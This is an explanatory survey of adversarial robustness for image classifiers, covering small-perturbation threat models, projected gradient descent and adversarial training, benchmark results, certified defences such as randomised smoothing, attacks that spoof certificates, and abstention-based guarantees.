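# Small-perturbation threat models and what robustness results say about real adversaries

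## What a small-perturbation robustness result measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, and most of their tests let the attacker alter each picture only slightly. People who attack deployed systems don't have to keep to that limit. A spammer can send any message that gets through, and a burglar who can't fool the camera may come in by another door. An open-ended adversary is an attacker, human or AI, who may choose its inputs, its methods and its point of entry. A fixed defender is a defence that does not change while it is under attack. Does robustness to slight changes carry over to attackers who can do more? And does a failure, under the tests' narrow rules or outside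 them, show that a fixed defender will lose to an open-ended adversary?

Broadly, an "adversarial example" is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use this definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, but they observe that much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, to mean an input that the model handles correctly, plus a small change that makes the model err.

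Defining a successful attack requires a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody could show that a claimed defence is wrong. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. It may have white-box access, meaning it knows the model's internals, or black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs and see outputs. Most of the dispute is about what the attacker can do, which is usually defined by a limit on how much it can change the input.

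### Norms, budgets and the attacker's problem

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers. The field does much of its testing on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs that each show one of ten kinds of thing, such as a cat, a ship or a horse. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. That makes 3,072 numbers per photograph, each a whole number from 0 to 255.

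An attack adds a list of changes, δ, to the picture x, and an Lp norm measures how big δ is. The L0 norm counts the values that changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old picture and the new one, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size of δ, in the chosen norm, that the threat model allows.

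For CIFAR-10, the usual budget is an L-infinity norm of 8/255. Researchers rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so this budget lets each value change by up to eight of the original levels. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, each in its own direction. Hardly anyone would notice if the same picture were shifted sideways by one pixel, but wherever a black pixel was next to a white one, a value would change by the full 255 levels, about 32 times the budget. The threat model therefore excludes this shift, even though it leaves the picture's content unchanged. Gilmer and colleagues use this example to show how poorly Lp distance tracks what people see.

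Inside the rules, the attacker has an optimisation problem to solve:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's internal parameters, y is the true label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly after the attacker has made the worst change it can find within the budget. The words "it can find" carry a lot of weight. Computing the true maximum is intractable in general, so the tester runs an approximate search, and a better search may turn up failures that the first one missed. As Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point out, a robust accuracy that rests on attacks is probably only an upper bound on the true figure. (Certified robustness, a proof that no change within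 the budget alters the model's answer on a given input, removes this doubt, though only for changes within the budget.)

### Where the bound came from

Research on adversarial examples began as a study of what neural networks learn, not as a security measure. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported these examples as one of two counter-intuitive properties. They searched for the smallest change to an image, measured by the L2 norm, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. The changes they found were too small to see, but they made the network label pictures of quite different things "ostrich". This raised the question of why a network that had learned to recognize a school bus would label it an ostrich after an invisible change.

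In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation for adversarial examples that also motivated the L-infinity bound. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range, they reasoned, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every value changes by less than that. Yet it may react strongly, because many small changes can add up. Suppose the model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds the results, and the average size of a weight is m. An attacker who raises each value by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative increases the total by ε × m × n. With the CIFAR-10 budget, that increase is about 96m, whereas moving a single value with an average-sized weight across its whole range changes the total by only m.

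Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moves each input value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale made one network misread 89.4% of the attacked images. When they trained a network of the same kind on a mixture of ordinary and attacked digits, the error on attacked images fell to 17.9%.

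The argument from pixel precision supports a budget of 1/255, but not 8/255 or 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues justified 0.25 separately, on the ground that MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white. The bound has stayed in use because it is convenient. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, wrote that Lp adversarial examples were intended in the 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to score, in the hope that its solution would generalise to other problems. Scoring is indeed easy, because researchers can assume that an image close to a labelled one has the same label. A computer can then make and score millions of new test images, which a person would normally have to label one by one.

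### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The method that still dominates the benchmark is due to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote attack and defence as a single problem: choose the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, where the loss on each picture is the worst the attacker can cause within the budget. The inner half of the problem is the attacker's maximisation given above. To solve it approximately they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which amounts to the fast gradient sign method in small repeated steps:

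1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Move each value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has left the permitted range, put it back at the nearest edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

For example, a value of 100 has a permitted range of 92 to 108. If the step is two levels, the random start is 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

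Adversarial training adds this attack to an ordinary training loop. For each batch of training pictures, the program runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of two levels each, within a budget of eight. The procedure takes a lot of computation because every training step contains several attack steps. It also needs a large network, because small ones trained this way sometimes assigned every picture to the same class.

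The resulting classifier was 87.3% accurate on clean pictures and 45.8% accurate under a 20-step white-box attack. Accuracy depended heavily on what the attacker knew. When the attacker ran seven steps of PGD on the network itself, accuracy was 50.0%. When the attacker had to compute the changes on another network and transfer them, accuracy was 64.2% if that network was a separately trained robust copy and 86.0%, almost the clean figure, if it was an ordinarily trained copy.

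Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and they described their formulation as a security guarantee against "any adversary". The conjecture has held up reasonably well, but the guarantee covers only adversaries who stay within the permitted changes, whatever search method they use.

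### The standard benchmark in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness, runs AutoAttack on every model that researchers submit. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that includes versions of PGD and one black-box method. To keep a fixed test meaningful, RobustBench accepts only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify, because defences that break these rules often just make the gradient harder to follow. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

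Those extra results can change the ranking. MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first in the table, but an attack adapted to its distinguishing component lowers the figure to 73.10%. Another defence falls from 18.50% to 7.40%. With such corrections, the top model on the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in April 2026 was from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still ranks it first. Mądry and colleagues' model has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same test. An ordinarily trained network in the table has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

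Adversarial training has improved robustness by about thirty points since the 2017 method, as measured by strong attacks on a fixed task. That is more progress than most security research has made, but it is slow for a problem that its inventors meant to be easy. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still count the problem as largely unsolved in *Position*, a paper on adversarial machine learning for language models.

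Making a model robust lowers its ordinary accuracy, which papers on defences seldom spell out. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 gets 99.5% of clean pictures right, while the ten most robust models average 93.65%. Part of the gap comes from weaker network designs, but when Bunzel matched designs as closely as possible, the robust CIFAR-10 models at this budget still trailed by an average of 7.59 percentage points.

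Lower accuracy on unmodified pictures is also a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the model gets one wrong. Such an attacker would succeed with about one picture in sixteen against the ten most robust models, and one in two hundred against the best ordinary model. Which model is better therefore depends on who is sending the pictures. If attacks within the budget always defeat the best ordinary model, as they do the ordinary network on the leaderboard, the leading robust model gets more pictures right overall only when at least about 7% of all pictures come from attackers who keep to the budget. If attackers are rarer than that, or use other methods, the ordinary model may get more right.

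Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether more computing power would close the remaining gap. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on synthetic images of varying quantity and quality, then fitted curves to the results. The curves flatten out near 90% robust accuracy. The researchers estimate that, without better methods, even reaching human level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

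They then looked at why the curves flatten. Their best model had failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures, and they showed these to three people and to the language model GPT-4. From the responses, they judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had either blurred the original object beyond recognition or, in 39% of the invalid cases, replaced it with a recognisable object of another class. If people would have correctly labelled the 7,371 pictures the model got right, their average score on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to where the curves level off. The three people were all on the research team, so the score may not be accurate to two decimal places. Still, the finding undercuts the assumption that made the bound convenient to score, which is that changes within it never alter what the picture shows. Some changes of eight levels do, and a model that keeps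 the old label then gets credit for an answer most people would call wrong. The bound also excludes some harmless changes, such as shifting the picture by one pixel.

### What attackers may submit

Gilmer and colleagues tried to find a real system where the attacker fits the small-change rules. They sorted attackers by action space, the set of inputs an attacker can submit, and looked for a plausible case of each.

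| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input it did not choose, with changes that no human can detect | No compelling case; a common suggestion is a subtly altered stop sign |
| Content-preserving perturbation | An input it did not choose, with any change that keeps the content | A pirate stream of a pay-per-view boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
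| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would seem genuine to a person | A television advertisement that gives a hidden order to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the necessary content or function | A spam email, which has to deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

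The pirate's viewers want to see the fight, so they tolerate heavy cropping or a recording of a television screen as long as they can follow it, and pirates do use transformations this crude. The spammer has no original picture to stay close to and can write the message from scratch. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, neither of which requires any knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may have advantages, such as going unnoticed for longer, but argue that subtlety is a preference and that an attacker who can't manage it will do something cruder.

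The standard rules give the attacker a randomly drawn test picture and a small Lp budget. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that had used these rules by 2018. The rules are closest to the top row of the table, for which the search found no convincing case. Gilmer and colleagues made that judgement in 2018 and allowed that a realistic case might yet appear. They also allowed for non-security reasons to study small changes, including the original puzzle.

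### From success to safety, from failure to danger

People draw two conclusions from robustness results. The first is that a model that withstands small changes in the laboratory will also withstand real attackers, and the second is that real attackers will beat a model that fails under small changes. The two conclusions need separate testing.

Let S be the set of inputs that the budget allows and T the set that a real attacker could submit. Robustness on all of S implies robustness on T only if T lies inside S. In the lower four rows of the table it does not, so success on S does not imply safety against a real attacker. One can still hope, as an empirical matter, that a model that has learned to ignore small changes has learned something more general about its inputs. Gilmer and colleagues already doubted this in 2018, because the best solutions to the Lp problem seemed not to generalise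 to other threat models.

Inferring real danger from a laboratory failure looks safer, because it requires only that S lie inside T. If a real attacker can do everything the laboratory attacker can, then the real attacker can also cause every laboratory failure. Carlini and colleagues rely on this when they say that Lp robustness does not imply robustness under realistic threat models, but that a lack of Lp robustness "almost certainly" implies a lack of robustness under those models. Rando and colleagues similarly call robustness within the bound a necessary but not sufficient condition.

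But S does not always lie inside T. The laboratory attacker usually reads the model's internals and sets every input value exactly. A malware author has to produce a program that still runs, and someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot control the light or the camera angle. Mangal and colleagues defend research on the Lp bound, but they acknowledge the complaint that its attacker is both too weak, because real adversaries are not limited by the bound, and too strong, because many of them lack the complete control over inputs that it assumes.

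Even where the containment holds, it yields only a wrong label. Whether a wrong label gets the attacker what it wants depends on the rest of the system and on whether the defender responds. Under the standard rules, the defender builds one model and never changes it, while the attacker can take its time studying it. Spam filtering is instead a repeated game, in which the defender sees what got through and can retrain on it. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who moves after the attacker can learn from samples of the attack and has a significant advantage until the attacker adapts.

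## Theory: what a robustness guarantee covers and leaves out

When the laboratory attacker's set of inputs, S, and the real attacker's set, T, overlap but neither contains the other, a model's success or failure in the laboratory does not determine how it will perform against the real attacker. A laboratory failure matters only if the input that caused it is also in T.

S and T often overlap for the Lp attacker. Someone who uploads an image file sets every pixel value in it, so T contains S as long as the website classifies the file before resizing or compressing it. An attacker who paints a road sign has only indirect control over the pixel values a camera records. An Lp attack may need one pixel value to rise by eight levels while its neighbour falls by eight, and the lens and the weather will blur such fine differences.

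A model's failure under Lp perturbations is therefore strong evidence that it will fail against an attacker who uploads files, but weak evidence that it will fail against one who paints signs. Carlini and colleagues endorse the inference from Lp failure to real failure but do not prove it. They note that in malware detection, an attacker may find it hard even to work out what the model's input features are.

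An attacker may also fail to find a harmful input that is in T. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, all attackers had the same perturbation budget, and so the same set of inputs to choose from, but those who couldn't read the network's internals found far fewer inputs that fooled it.

Even where the sets don't nest, a laboratory failure can be informative as a proof of concept. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes an attack that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole. Carlini grants that nobody is going to do this to anyone, but argues that it points to something fundamental about how machine-learning models behave. Mangal and colleagues explain what that might be with a thought experiment in which a classifier labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball, and tennis balls appeared with dogs in its training pictures.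 An invisible pattern that flips a label is the same kind of fault, because it determines the classifier's answer despite meaning nothing to people.

On this reading, the attacker is mainly a way to search for faults, and a fault can matter even if nobody intends harm. A website that tries thousands of pictures and promotes whichever get the most clicks is also running a search, and may end up favouring pictures that its own filter gets wrong. Random testing is a poor way to find such faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. But a proof of concept shows only that bad inputs exist, not how much a real attacker would have to spend to find one or whether it would be worth anything.

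### From failed attacks to proofs

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a method may fail to find a proof for an input that is in fact robust. Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound, and *LiST* (2026), a paper on training certifiable networks, uses the two figures to bracket the true one.

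Deciding exactly whether any change within the budget alters the label is NP-complete for the most common type of network, so no known method is fast on every large network. Mangal and colleagues report that leading methods in a 2021 competition needed up to five minutes per picture to settle 80% of cases on one small network. Practical methods therefore approximate, and they err towards refusing a certificate.

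Randomised smoothing gets round the problem by not analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier and build a second one on top of it. To label a picture, the program makes many copies, adds random noise to every value in each copy, runs the original classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the original classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label for every change whose L2 norm is less than

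R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius R is about 1.16.

The proof relies on the fact that changing the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of δ. If that length is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which original classifier would lose the most votes. Its boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ, and its vote for the winning label falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.5 can cut the vote from 99% to about 91% at worst. A change of size 1.16 could cut it to one half, where the guarantee ends. Since this worst-case classifier is consistent with the observed vote, nobody can prove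 a larger radius from the vote alone.

In practice the program has to estimate p. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to put a lower limit on p, accepting a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. Certifying each picture from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is at most about four times σ.

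The table gives their ImageNet results and the change to each value that each radius would allow if an attacker spread the change evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has 150,528 values.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean pictures | Even change per value, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.31 |
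| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.97 |

The radius of 1.16 in the worked example allows a change of about three quarters of one level per value if spread evenly. Concentrating the change in one spot doesn't help the attacker much. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by the full range, so its L2 size is √3, or 1.73, already outside the certified radius. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers half a percent of the picture, and turning it from black to white has an L2 size of about 27.7, about 24 times the radius. The certificate does not establish whether such a patch would fool the classifier. Smoothing would need a σ of about 7 to cover the patch, seven times the whole range from black to white, and no classifier would recognise much through that much noise.

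Certification now takes much less computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks built so that any change to the input moves the scores by at most L times the size of that change. For these networks, the winning score's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2 × L, is a certified L2 radius. If L is 1 and the lead is 0.7, the radius is about 0.5, and computing it takes one run of the network instead of 100,000.

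*LipNeXt* (2026) scaled this design up to a billion parameters and beat earlier networks of this kind on ImageNet by 8% at a radius of 1 and by 3% at 36/255. In November 2026, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* reported a method that checks finished networks and raises verified accuracy by 2 to 11.5% over its predecessor. With these gains, more pictures have a certificate, but the certificates cover the same small changes as before. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 36/255 comes to less than a tenth of a level per value.

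### What verified accuracy guarantees

A certificate covers one input, but a person deploying a model wants to know how accurate it will be on all the inputs it receives. Mangal and colleagues proved a theorem that connects the two. It uses the model's verified accuracy, which is the probability that the model is both correct and certified on an unaltered input. For any source of inputs, if an attacker changes each one by at most ε, using any rule, the model's accuracy on the altered inputs will be no lower than its verified accuracy on the unaltered ones.

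The theorem holds because a model that is right about x and has a certificate there gives x + δ the same label, which is still right if the true label never changes within ε of an ordinary input. The theorem assumes this, and also that ordinary inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart. Measuring verified accuracy on a sample adds a little uncertainty. With 10,000 test inputs, the chance that the measured figure is more than 1.2 percentage points too high is at most 5%, by a standard inequality.

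Testing against a set of attacks can't provide a lower bound like this. A running system can also use certificates as a filter, refusing to answer whenever it can't certify its answer. If an input passes, every input within ε of it gets the same label, including the original that a bounded attacker started from, so the attacker hasn't changed the label. But the attacker can still make the system refuse an input by moving it to a point where certification fails. Cohen and colleagues point out that the voting program in randomised smoothing has a similar weakness, because an attacker can engineer a near-tie that makes the program abstain.

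Mangal and colleagues defend the Lp bound as a "minimal requirement" for using models where security matters. They argue that nobody can formally define when two pictures look alike to a person. One could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a proof that relied on the second would then be worthless. The Lp norm is at least a definition that a proof can use. An Lp bound can also cover changes such as rotation, since a researcher can describe a rotation by its angle and bound the angle. They also cite evidence that Lp robustness can improve robustness to other kinds of change, though this has to be tested by experiment.

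The case for a small-perturbation guarantee is good when the attacker can upload a file, because a model that fails under tiny changes fails against this attacker, whatever else it can withstand. The case is weaker when attackers can't make such changes, because smoothing, like adversarial training, lowers accuracy. In Cohen and colleagues' results, raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered accuracy on clean images from 67% to 44%. A hospital or a carmaker could reasonably refuse to accept that loss for protection against changes its attackers can't make.

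### True certificates on wrong labels

An attacker who ignores the bound can also get a certificate for a wrong label. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduces the Shadow Attack, which does not limit the norm of the change. It overlays the picture with smooth light and shade by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring values, large overall shifts in colour, and differences between the red, green and blue changes. People tend to overlook such a pattern even when its L2 norm is large. The attack also raises the probability of a wrong label on hundreds of noisy copies of the picture at once. This puts the altered picture deep inside the region that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, and the certificate issued there is mathematically valid. In one example, a smoothed classifier labelled an altered picture of a black swan as a hook, with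 a large certified radius.

An unusually small certified radius would have given users some warning of these attacked pictures on ImageNet, but would have misled them on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, attacked pictures had a larger average certified radius than unmodified ones at all four noise levels tested, including 0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, the averages were about equal at σ = 0.25, but the attacked pictures had the smaller average at σ = 0.5 (0.38 against 0.61) and σ = 1.0 (0.64 against 1.04). Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet picture to save computation, so a fuller search might have closed the gap.

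They also attacked a method that certifies against L-infinity changes by passing ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, eight large networks gave a wrong label with a certificate to 33% of attacked pictures on average, and the right label with a certificate to only 29% of ordinary pictures.

Under the convention that Carlini and colleagues recommend, none of this breaks the defence, because its guarantee doesn't cover large changes. But this does refute a common reading of the certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate gives a distance to the nearest input that gets a different label, and the label at the centre may already be wrong. They imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label, with a constant vote of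 75%. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify every picture to a radius of 0.34.

Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can read the certificates learns where not to search for adversarial examples, and they advise showing certificates only to trusted users. Brau and colleagues, who favour certification, agree that it establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certifying correctness would require the true label at the time of use, which would make the classifier largely unnecessary.

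### When the true label changes inside the ball

A certified label can also become wrong while the attacker stays inside the ball, the set of all inputs within the perturbation budget. Ordinary adversarial examples make a model change its answer when it should not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) studied the opposite fault, in which an attacker changes what the picture shows and the model keeps its old answer. It found that classifiers trained for Lp robustness were more vulnerable to this than undefended ones.

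Much the same group, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, measured the effect with human judges in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They used the handwritten digits of MNIST, where researchers had trained and certified models for L-infinity budgets as large as 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale. With that budget, an attacker can turn black to 0.4 and white to 0.6, leaving a fifth of the contrast. This is enough to fade out one stroke of a digit and draw in another.

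Their program took a digit, found the closest digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the first to look more like the second. They also altered 50 digits by hand in a simple image editor that enforced the perturbation budget. 40 people labelled the results. At a budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the handmade ones.

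One of the models they tested had a proof of at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96 of the program's 100 digits, about what the proof would lead one to expect, but it agreed with the human judges on only about 60% of those digits and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but Mangal and colleagues' theorem assumes that the true label stays constant inside the ball. That assumption fails here, so accuracy is no longer guaranteed to be at least 87%. Researchers can measure how far apart the pictures in a dataset are, but to check this assumption they have to show altered pictures to people.

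Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of radius solves the problem. A distance measure is aligned if, for any picture x, every picture that shows the same thing as x is closer to x than any picture that shows something else. Lp norms are not aligned. Suppose ε* is the size of the smallest change that turns x into a picture of something else. A model that is robust only up to ε* may mislabel pictures further away that still show the same thing as x, while a model that is robust beyond ε* must give x's label to at least one picture that shows something else. They also prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because with one, you could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example.

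Mangal and colleagues start from nearly the same premise, that nobody can formalise similarity, and conclude that the field should keep the Lp norm as a stand-in. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that pursuing Lp robustness may be "inherently futile" as a way to get models that resist arbitrary adversarial examples. These conclusions are largely compatible when the ball is small. A small ball excludes most harmless changes but seldom contains one that alters the picture's meaning, so the guarantee is sound but narrow. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a change of L2 size 19, more than six times the largest radius in the table above. Current ImageNet certificates cover radii far too small to include changes of meaning like this. The L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 already allows some, judging by the invalid pictures that Bartoldson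 and colleagues found.

Even a small budget doesn't remove the side effect entirely. Digit classifiers trained with budgets below 0.1 still did worse than an undefended one on Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits. In a separate test, the program altered about 25 pixels per digit, with no limit on how much each pixel could change. The undefended network's labels matched people's new labels 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for the robust models. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced this gap but didn't eliminate it.

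### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

Spoofed certificates and changed labels both arise because the threat model has to specify the attacker's inputs in advance. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops that requirement. It allows the attacker to submit any input and, in exchange, allows the model to decline to answer.

A classifier that must always answer can't offer any guarantee here, because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit it over and over until the error rate is 100%. A fixed rule for abstaining doesn't solve this either, since the repeated input may look perfectly ordinary on its own. Only the pile of near-identical inputs gives the attack away. The learner therefore has to see a batch of the attacker's inputs, without their true labels, before deciding which ones to answer. The procedure, called Rejectron, goes like this:

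1. Train a classifier h from some chosen family on n labelled examples.
2. Take n ordinary test inputs, and let an attacker who knows h, the data and the procedure replace any number of them with anything at all.
3. Search the same family for a classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
4. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat the search on what remains until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share of the test inputs.

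Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true labelling rule belongs to the family. That rule fits the training data, so if h were still wrong about many of the remaining test inputs, the rule would disagree with h on those inputs and the search would have continued. The procedure also rejects few ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training example and ordinary inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

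With probability at least 1 − δ, two shares are both at most

ε* = √((2d/n) × log₂ 2n) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

One rate is the share of the test batch that the model answers wrongly, and the other is the share of the original ordinary inputs that it would reject. The VC dimension, d, measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. For a simple family with d = 10, a batch of n = 100,000 and 99% confidence, ε* is about 6%. For d = one million, a modest figure for a neural network, reaching the same 6% requires about 20 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs.

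This guarantee holds even if the attacker can choose any inputs, but it requires a defender who can respond to the attack. The classifier h stays fixed, and the learner chooses which inputs to answer after the attacker has moved. This is hard to arrange when a system must answer immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a website could run the procedure daily and send the rejected images for inspection, but users may have seen those images by then. In a small experiment with handwritten letters, an attacker repeatedly submitted letters that the classifier got wrong, and a simple variant of the procedure kept accuracy high while rejecting mostly the attacker's inputs.

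The guarantee limits the rate of wrong answers, so whether it helps depends on the attacker's aim. In the example, it permits up to about 6,000 wrong answers in a batch of 100,000. This would hinder a spammer who needs many messages to get through, but not a burglar who needs to get past the camera once. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many of the attacker's inputs the model rejects, so if the attacker replaces the whole batch, the model may reject every input.

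Real data rarely fit any family of classifiers perfectly, and the guarantee weakens quickly when they don't. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the family is wrong about 1% of inputs, no method can in general push the combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of 10%, the square root of 1%. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to trade errors against rejections, so that allowing more rejections reduces errors. It also shows that a method that can only accept or refuse a whole batch can be used to build one that decides input by input. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a new algorithm for choosing which inputs to answer.

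Other work extends abstention beyond a single batch. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies it to systems that learn to act by copying demonstrations. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026), an attacker inserts chosen inputs into an ordinary stream. The learner may abstain on the injected inputs without penalty, but it must still answer the ordinary ones.

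## Image experiments: robust models meet attacks they were not trained on

Many classifiers have to classify each input immediately, so they must rely on what they learned in training and can't wait for a batch to reject suspicious inputs. No theorem settles whether robustness to small Lp changes carries over to other attacks, but experimenters can test this by keeping the model fixed and changing the attack. They call an attack unforeseen if the defender did not train or design against it.

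### The ImageNet-UA benchmark

The term comes from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, in which Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. They used eight attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|
| L-infinity | Every pixel value, up to a fixed change in each |
| L2 | Every pixel value, up to a fixed straight-line distance |
| L1 | Every pixel value, up to a fixed total of all the changes |
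| Elastic | A smooth warping of the picture |
| JPEG | The numbers that a compressed image file stores in place of pixels |
| Fog | The thickness and shape of artificial fog |
| Snow | The brightness and direction of artificial snowflakes |
| Gabor | Patches of striped noise laid over the picture |

Each attack uses the gradient to find the most harmful version of its distortion. Random snowfall has little effect on a classifier, but fainter snow caused confident errors when Kang and colleagues optimised the flakes.

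They adversarially trained 48 networks of a common design, ResNet-50, against the eight attacks, using 100 of ImageNet's categories. They then attacked each network by taking 200 gradient steps towards a randomly chosen wrong label. Causing one particular error is harder than causing any error, so the resulting accuracies are somewhat higher than they would be if any wrong label counted as a success.

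Nobody can say how much snow is equivalent to a change of eight levels, so Kang and colleagues calibrated each attack against the best defence they had. They chose six strengths per attack. The range ran from a strength that hardly lowers the accuracy of a network trained against that attack to one that cuts it below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people. At each strength they recorded the best accuracy that training against the attack could achieve, which they call the adversarial training accuracy (ATA). A model's Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR) against attack A is then

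UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

where Acc is the model's own accuracy under the attack at each strength. For L-infinity, the six strengths are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels, and the ATA falls from 84.6% to 12.9%, with an average of 60.5%. An ordinarily trained network has a UAR of 7.3 against this attack, so its average accuracy over the six strengths is only about 4.4%. A score of 100 would mean that a model did as well overall as the networks trained for the purpose.

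The main score, mUAR, is the mean UAR across the six attacks other than L-infinity and L2. The defender may use those two in training.

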